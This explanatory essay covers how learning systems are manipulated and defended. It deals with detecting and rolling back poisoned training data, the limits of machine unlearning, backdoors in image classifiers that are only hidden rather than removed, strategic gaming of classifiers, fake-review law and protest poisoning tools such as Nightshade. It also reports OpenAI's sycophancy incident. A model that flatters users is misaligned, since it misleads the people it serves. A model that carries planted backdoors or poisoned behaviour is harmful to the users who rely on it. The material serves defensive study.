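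OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to give more weight to the judgement of people who try a model by hand. The last change may be the most valuable, because a test for sycophancy won't catch the next unexpected fault. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change to the model contributed to the sycophancy. The case is therefore strong evidence that the tests had gaps, but weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. It also shows that votes could influence a commercial model, as they did in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

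### Stopping the damage and rolling back

When an operator suspects manipulation, the order of work is roughly this:

1. Stop learning. Pause retraining and store new data separately.
2. Limit the harm with a quick fix, such as OpenAI's new system prompt, or by suspending automatic penalties.
3. Return to a version from before the manipulation began.
4. Find the bad data and remove it.
5. Retrain, add the incident to the reference set, and repeat all the tests.

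For the third step, the version just before the alarm may be too recent. If a system retrains weekly and the cumulative test takes 29 days to raise an alarm, the last four or five versions may already have learned from bad data. Operators who face gradual attacks should keep several months of old versions, along with the data and software each one needs.

Rolling a model back to an earlier version discards everything useful it has learned since then. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a more complete repair, which restores the copy saved just before the attack and then repeats the later training with clean data. The result is equivalent to a model that was never attacked. If training took 100 passes through the data and the attack began at pass 81, the operator has to repeat 20 passes, a fifth of the training. To do this, the operator needs a copy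 saved just before the attack and must know reliably when the attack began.

The operator should also check data collected while the manipulated version was in use, even if it came from honest people, because that version's mistakes may have become training labels. Before using this data, the operator should relabel it with the restored version or by hand.

Monitoring should be more sensitive just after a restart, in case the repair hasn't worked. A simple way to do this is to start the cumulative sum at half its threshold instead of 0. In the version described in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of half a standard deviation from 38 observations to 29, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430.

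### Finding the bad data

Good records are the best starting point for finding manipulated items. When operators know of one, they can use the records to look for others from the same account, from accounts that acted with it, or about the same target.

The operator of a small system can also search for the bad data by retraining. With 64 daily batches of data, the operator trains a copy on half of them, checks for the bad behaviour, and keeps halving whichever part causes it. If a single batch is responsible, six rounds will find it. The search can fail if the attacker spread the bad data over many batches, because each half may contain too little of it to cause the behaviour.

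For larger models, researchers estimate each training item's influence on a particular result. The usual formula is:

influence of item *i* on test case *t* = −*g*ₜᵀ *H*⁻¹ *gᵢ*

Here *gᵢ* and *gₜ* measure how the model's error on each item changes when its parameters change, and *H* describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current parameters. The result estimates how much the error on the test case would change if the training item counted slightly more. A large negative value means the item helped produce the tested behaviour.

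Attempts to trace bad behaviour back to poisoned training data have had mixed results. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, tried to do this from a single example of the behaviour and found even the most advanced standard methods unreliable. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, did better with models fine-tuned to summarise text. They picked out the most influential training items and checked them for signs of poisoning, such as a cheerful summary of a gloomy article. Between 85% and 92% of the items they flagged were poisoned. These figures don't count the poisoned items they missed, which matter most for retraining.

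The number of manipulated items left in the training data is a better guide to whether harm will remain than the percentage found. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data had been manipulated, removing 80% of the bad items and retraining did not remove the harm. In a set of 50,000 items, that would leave 100 bad ones. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and the operator found 90% of them, 250 would remain, which was enough for a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

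### Can a model unlearn poisoned data?

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of specific data from a trained model, which is called "machine unlearning". In 2021 Anderson told CSO that practical unlearning was years away. It still isn't reliable for most models that learn by gradual adjustment, such as neural networks.

Removing the influence of bad data is easy for models that only count. In the SpamBayes example, subtracting the 101 attack messages from the totals returns the rare word's raw score from 0.91 to 0, its value without the attack. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a system that also labels new data for itself. Deleting an item can change some of those labels, so the method finds and rechecks every label that might have changed. It matched full retraining in all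 2,400 tests. But a model in which every part allowed exact deletion classified only 49% of images correctly on a standard ten-category test. Building on an existing neural network raised this to 98%, but the method couldn't remove anything the network itself had learned.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight faster alternatives to full retraining for neural networks. The conditions were generous, as each method received a complete list of the poisoned items and could use up to 10% of the original training effort. None consistently matched retraining in tests on an image classifier and a small language model.

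The simplest method, extra training on clean data, repaired general damage. In the worst case, poisoning had cut the image classifier's accuracy to 70%, and this method raised it to 87%, compared with 89% for retraining. But the method usually failed against narrowly targeted attacks. The researchers suggest that the poison had moved the model in a direction that clean data hardly affects, which would also explain why adding more clean data often fails to dilute an attack.

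Thota and Nilizadeh got more encouraging results from gradient ascent, which reverses training by increasing the model's error on the bad items. On average it restored 85% of the summarisers' original behaviour with a quarter to a sixth of the resources needed for retraining, and 78% to 82% when attackers tried to get around the defence. Pawelczyk and colleagues had also tried gradient ascent, but in one of their tests the image classifier did no better than chance afterwards. The method's success seems to depend heavily on the task and on careful settings. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied with the type of attack, even when the operator had identified all the poisoned data.

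It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted backdoors in an image classifier and assumed that the defender had found only 10% of the poisoned images. Retraining without those images left the backdoors working 76% to 100% of the time. Editing one layer of the network reduced this to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but a single further training step, on 120 clean images and eight poisoned ones, brought it back to between 76% and 100%. A model that had never been poisoned stayed at 1% to 2% after the same step, so the edit had hidden the backdoor without removing it.

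They also proved that no test of a model's outputs can rule this out. For any model that seems to have forgotten something, someone could build another with identical outputs that still stores the information in a hidden layer, where it doesn't affect the answer. They suggest comparing the model's hidden layers with those of models retrained without the data. This comparison helps researchers evaluate a method, but an operator who already has a properly retrained model can use that model instead.

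The backdoor's quick return is a particular problem for systems that keep learning, because the next batch may well contain a few undetected poisoned items. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test language models, which might behave differently. Until there is better evidence, an operator can use unlearning to reduce harm for a few days, but should not train the edited model on new data and should replace it with a retrained one.

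## Making manipulation unprofitable

People manipulate learning systems because they expect the gain to outweigh the money and effort required. An operator who can't detect every false input can still make manipulation harder or less rewarding, but most ways of doing so also leave honest people somewhat worse off.

### Why a pass mark invites gaming

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming as a game with two moves. First, an institution publishes a rule for accepting people. Then each person, whose true measurements are *x*, chooses the measurements *y* to present, so as to maximise

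*f(y)* − *c(x, y)*

where *f(y)* is the value of the decision to that person and *c(x, y)* is the cost of the change. People therefore change their inputs when the gain exceeds the cost. For example, the number of books in a pupil's home predicts success at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

Suppose applicants have true scores from 0 to 100, and those with 60 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 10 to each applicant, and each extra point costs 1. Applicants buy points even if they would only break even. With a pass mark of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more gets in. Raising the mark to 70 restores the right result, because reaching it is worthwhile only for people who start at 60 or above. But a qualified applicant with 65 has to spend 5 on points that don't make them more qualified.

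Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this cost the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. It is the minimum cost of the changes a qualified person needs to make to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. The table assumes that qualified applicants are spread evenly between 60 and 100.

| Pass mark | Unqualified applicants who get in | Qualified applicants who face a cost | Social burden |
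|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Those from 50 to 60 | None | 0 |
| 65 | Those from 55 to 60 | Those from 60 to 65 | 0.31 |
| 70 | None | Those from 60 to 70 | 1.25 |
| 75 | None | Those from 60 to 75; those below 65 give up | 2.81 |

Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution can't improve on the accuracy of the ordinary pass mark without increasing the burden. They recommend considering intermediate pass marks. In the example, a mark of 65 shuts out half the range of unqualified applicants with a quarter of the burden.

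The burden can also fall unequally. If one group has to spend 2 per point, perhaps because its members have less money or worse advice, they can add only five points. With a mark of 70, those who score between 60 and 65 fail, while equally qualified people in other groups pass. Milli and colleagues found that such gaps widen as the institution becomes more accurate. Smoothed product ratings and trust scores for websites can also disadvantage good newcomers, who have to earn a reputation that established rivals already have.

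To set the best mark, an operator needs to know how much money or effort each change takes. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for when these costs have a simple structure, but proved that the general problem is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to finding rules that need only be better than their close alternatives. Rough estimates of the costs may still be good enough. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when its cost estimates were wrong and spammers did little gaming. It relied on features that spammers can't easily give up, such as a link to malware, without which the message has no purpose.

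### Signals that improve only with real quality

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask how a rule can make honest improvement the best strategy. Raising the passing score, by contrast, treats all effort to score better as waste.

In one classroom example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade by 3 points and studying by 2. If each counts for half the grade, studying adds 2 points and cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

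This works only if dishonesty isn't too productive. For two measurements, the condition is

*s*₁/*d*₁ + *s*₂/*d*₂ ≥ 1

where *s* is what an hour of honest effort adds to a measurement and *d* is what an hour of faking that measurement adds. Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33. If an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points, it would be 0.8, and no weighting could make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if any rule that rewards higher measurements can encourage the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. A more complicated formula therefore can't rescue a bad choice of signals.

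Their other example is a restaurant on a review site. It can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both reviews and visits. A shop could similarly combine star ratings with data on refunds and repeat purchases. A seller can buy a five-star rating cheaply but can't easily stop real customers from returning a bad product. The approach fails when a single dishonest action improves every signal, so a shop should check whether the accounts that leave fake ratings also make fake repeat purchases.

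### When retraining settles down

Each time an operator retrains, people face a new rule and may change their behaviour again. Suppose a shop gives ratings a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Sellers fake more ratings when the weight is higher, and each retraining reduces the weight to match:

new *w* = 1 − *s* · *w*, or 0 if that is negative

Here *s* is the strength of the sellers' response. If *s* is 0.5, the weight starts at 1, moves through 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.69, and settles at 0.67. If *s* is 1.5, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever, because sellers fake ratings until the shop ignores them, then stop, which makes ratings look reliable again.

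Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved a general version. Retraining settles on a stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

where *ε* measures how far the data shift when the model changes, *γ* how sharply the model's error rises away from its best settings, and *β* how fast the slope of the error changes with the settings or the data. When *ε* is too large, retraining can fail to settle. They also simulated a lender whose applicants could change three of ten measurements, such as their number of open credit lines. The lender's model settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and never settled when they responded strongly.

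A model can be stable without being good. In the shop example, sellers are still faking ratings when the weight settles at 0.67. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same response, so it doesn't cover someone who plans a gradual attack over many rounds.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when a model strongly influences its own data. A video site predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which makes people watch them more. Its next prediction is

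new *p* = (*a* · *q* + *b* · *p*) / (1 + *d*)

where *p* is the current prediction, *q* is the video's quality, *a* and *b* are the effects of quality and promotion, and *d* is a penalty that shrinks predictions. With *q* = 1, *a* = 0.1, *b* = 1.5 and no penalty, a prediction of 1 grows to 1.6, 2.5 and 3.9 and keeps growing. With *d* = 1 it falls to 0.8, 0.65 and 0.54, and settles at 0.2. A video twice as good settles at 0.4, so the better video ranks higher.

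But the penalty doesn't remove the effect of a steady supply of fake views. If someone adds 0.2 to the worse video's watch time in every round, its prediction settles at 0.6 and it overtakes the better video. This happens because the formula treats anything that doesn't depend on the model as a stable signal, whether it comes from quality or from a bot farm.

### What each measure does to the profit

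An operator can estimate the profit from manipulation like this:

profit = weekly gain · weeks − inputs needed · price per input / share counted − chance of a fine · size of the fine

In this invented example, a seller needs 50 fake reviews to be counted. Each review costs $10, and together they earn the seller an extra $100 a week for ten weeks.

| Measure | Manipulator's expected profit | Honest people who may suffer |
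|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 − $500 = $500 | Customers and rival sellers |
| Identity checks double the price of a fake review | $1,000 − $1,000 = $0 | People who lack documents or need to stay anonymous |
| The site silently ignores half the fake reviews | $1,000 − $1,000 = $0 | Reviewers whom the site ignores by mistake |
| The site removes the fakes after four weeks | $400 − $500 = −$100 | Reviewers whose honest reviews it deletes |
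| A 2% chance of a $50,000 fine | $1,000 − $500 − $1,000 = −$500 | Businesses that have to defend themselves against false accusations |

**Identity checks and deposits.** A manipulator needs many accounts and an honest person needs only one, so making accounts harder or more expensive to get mostly affects manipulators. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) put the price of a Reddit upvote at 2 cents. At that price, it would cost about 40 cents to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. The estimate rests on one seller's advertised price, but even ten times that would be trivial for a company. Reddit asks for proof that an account belongs to a person only when it already suspects a bot, which spares most honest users but doesn't hinder a manipulator whose accounts look normal. A refundable deposit would cost honest users little in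 the long run, but it would exclude people who can't spare the money. Neither measure stops someone who uses hijacked accounts.

A site can make manipulation less profitable by delaying or limiting feedback. A manipulator who learns immediately which reviews the site rejected can try 20 versions in an afternoon. If the site decides once a week, trying them one at a time takes 20 weeks. Testing them all at once from 20 accounts is faster, but it costs more and gives the site a cluster of accounts to detect. Honest people also need to know why a site rejected their review, so a site that limits automatic feedback should still let them ask a person.

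**Discounting instead of penalising.** If a shop punishes any product that receives fake reviews, a seller can remove a competitor by buying fake reviews for its product, as in the $500 campaign in the table. If the shop ignores the fakes, that seller has wasted $500. However, a manipulator who risks only the price of the inputs may keep trying until something works. It therefore makes sense to discount reviews that look suspicious, and to penalise sellers only with evidence of who paid, such as the recruitment messages that He and colleagues collected on Facebook.

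Penalties also bring legal disputes. When the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's policy against sites that rent out their reputation, Google replied in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* that the case was without merit and that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim. An operator that can ruin a business by demoting it should expect to defend its evidence.

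### Secrecy and accountability

Many operators keep their signals secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues say this isn't a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule by watching its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Small sellers, who can't afford the thousands of tests that a large seller can run, have to guess and may not find out which honest improvements would help.

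Google may now be going further and giving automated visitors false results. In *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers*, Montti (2026) suggested in October that Google might be trying to deter AI companies from scraping its results. Rank trackers, which load results automatically to see where their clients' sites appear, get the same false results.

The most detailed evidence is Nozzle's *Poisoned Google SERPs* (search engine results pages), an analysis of 29.9 million sets of search results. Nozzle called a page poisoned if fewer than half of its usual sites appeared anywhere in the results. Between 13 September and 21 October 2026, 22.6% of the sets it could judge had a poisoned first or second page, compared with 0.28% before. In one search for "white label local seo", all nine usual sites on the first page disappeared, and the replacements included a steakhouse's website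 and a directory of county health departments.

*Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (Rijo, 2026) reported a similar problem at a second company. DemandSphere's founder believes Google wants to stop AI labs from using its results to answer questions. In December, *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* (Montti, 2026) connected the disruption with Google's reports on fighting distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

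Both companies sell ranking data, so they have an interest in blaming Google for bad figures. But two separate collections showed the problem, and in about two thirds of Nozzle's cases a site's ranking collapsed and recovered within three days, which real rankings rarely do. Google therefore probably did serve false pages. It is less certain that it did so on purpose, since a fault in how it handles suspected bots could produce similar pages.

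If Google is doing this deliberately, it is an effective defence, because a scraper's operator can't tell from a normal-looking page that the scrape has failed. But it also misleads site owners and independent researchers. Bevendorff and colleagues could not have relied on a year of automated searches if a fifth of the results had been false. Anyone who audits a search engine should now repeat searches that give surprising results after a few days and have people check a sample in ordinary browsers.

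An operator can keep its detection methods secret and still be accountable. It can publish which qualities it rewards, explain penalties, hear appeals, and give independent auditors access to real results. Secrecy is easiest to justify for details that help only manipulators, such as the exact number of votes that triggers a check.

### What the law adds

Legal penalties can affect people who would simply open a new account if theirs were closed. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from creating, selling or knowingly buying fake reviews, including AI-written ones. It also bans buying or selling fake followers and views when the buyer uses them to misrepresent commercial influence. Courts can impose fines of more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025 the commission sent warning letters to ten companies.

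The United Kingdom explicitly banned fake reviews in April 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Websites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Google had already promised the authority in January 2025, under older law, to act against businesses and reviewers involved in fake reviews, and Amazon made similar commitments that June.

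European Union rules that took effect in May 2022 ban false reviews and require businesses that show reviews to say whether and how they check that the reviews come from real customers. National authorities enforce the rules. For widespread cross-border violations, the maximum fine they can impose must be at least 4% of a company's turnover in the countries concerned.

These fines are large compared with the profit from a single fake review. If a review is worth $100 to a seller, a 0.2% chance of a $50,000 fine cancels the gain. But the chance of paying may be close to zero for a seller who is abroad, uses a false name, or sets up a new company. The duties on platforms may therefore matter more than the ban on sellers, because regulators can find the platforms, and the platforms hold the evidence.

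The law also covers some inputs better than others. A paid review is clearly illegal, while a company that ranks itself first in its own list may only have to avoid misleading claims. Ordinary fraud law can cover some of the other cases, as it did with Michael Smith's streaming bots. But his sentence came more than eight years after a distributor first flagged the plays, so it did little to limit the harm.

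### Manipulation by people with no other say

So far this discussion has assumed that the operator's aims are legitimate. But an algorithm may set a courier's pay, determine whether listeners hear a musician, or be trained on an artist's work without permission. These people usually can't vote on the rules, negotiate them or afford a lawsuit, and they may lose their income if they leave the platform. Their data may be the only thing they have that the operator needs.

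Stuff's *is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares data poisoning with earlier sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. On this view, a rule against all manipulation protects whoever designed the system, even when its design is unfair. Some collective action involves no false data. In the #DeclineNow campaign, which worked much like a strike, couriers for the delivery company DoorDash agreed to refuse badly paid orders so that its algorithm would offer higher pay.

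Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). Members of a group change their own data in an agreed way, for example by adding a rare pattern to their CVs, so that a model learns to connect the pattern with the result they want. For an ideal learning program, a simplified version of their guarantee is

success ≥ 1 − *u* · (1 − *α*)/*α*

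where *α* is the group's share of the data and *u* is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the pattern. If the group supplies 1% of the data and the pattern appears in 0.01% of the rest, it succeeds at least 99% of the time. If the pattern appears in 1% of the rest, the guarantee falls to about 1%. The researchers trained models more than 2,000 times on CVs from a freelancing platform and found that very small groups could have a large effect, as the theory predicted. In another experiment, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how listeners could raise a song's recommendations by adding it to their playlists, with little technical skill.

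Artists who object to companies training models on their work can use Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024. It alters an image so slightly that people hardly notice, but a model that trains on enough of these images learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of picture. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a commercial-quality image generator's pictures of one subject. Nightshade is easier to justify than most data poisoning, because artists change only their own work and a company can avoid the damage by not copying it.

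Other campaigns target AI in general. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that the Reddit community r/poison gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. For a time, its members' posts caused the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to show users the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit did not act against the community because it considered the posts clearly satire.

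### Who gets hurt, and does it work?

Poisoned data often harms people who did not make the system. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a medicine is safe has no control over how its developer collected data. Faulty code can end up in software that other people depend on, and it is harder to check than a joke about rabies. This objection to poisoning is strongest against campaigns that spread plausible falsehoods to everyone. It is weaker against Nightshade and hardly applies to couriers who truthfully refuse bad orders.

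In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) agrees that AI systems can be easy to manipulate but doubts that manipulating them counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. Making an AI system give a wrong answer about the president doesn't get an artist paid or change a contract. An operator may respond by tightening its filters, which would exclude a larger number of honest contributors.

The evidence that protest poisoning works is mixed. AdNews quotes a researcher who calls such attacks "pretty effective", but its main example is one search summary that now appears to have been corrected. Such summaries usually draw on retrieved pages, so the case is weak evidence that anyone changed what a model had learned. Landymore noted that nobody knew how many sites would adopt Poison Fountain or how easily AI companies could filter out its data. In 2025 researchers presented LightShed, a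 program that detected Nightshade's changes in over 99% of altered images and could remove them.

Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found cases in which a second group acting on the same system cut the first group's success by as much as 75%. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) points out that collective action also suffers from free riders, who benefit without taking part. A company with a budget has fewer of these problems because it can pay people to do what a group of workers has to persuade its members to do. Under the formula, both have the same influence for the same share of the data.

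An operator therefore shouldn't leave its system easy to manipulate in the hope of helping people with little power. It can separate true signals from false ones, for example by treating couriers' real refusals as information about pay while discounting fake accounts. It can also address grievances directly, so that people have less reason to poison its data. This includes honouring requests not to train on someone's work, paying for data, and giving workers a way to challenge decisions and get rules changed.
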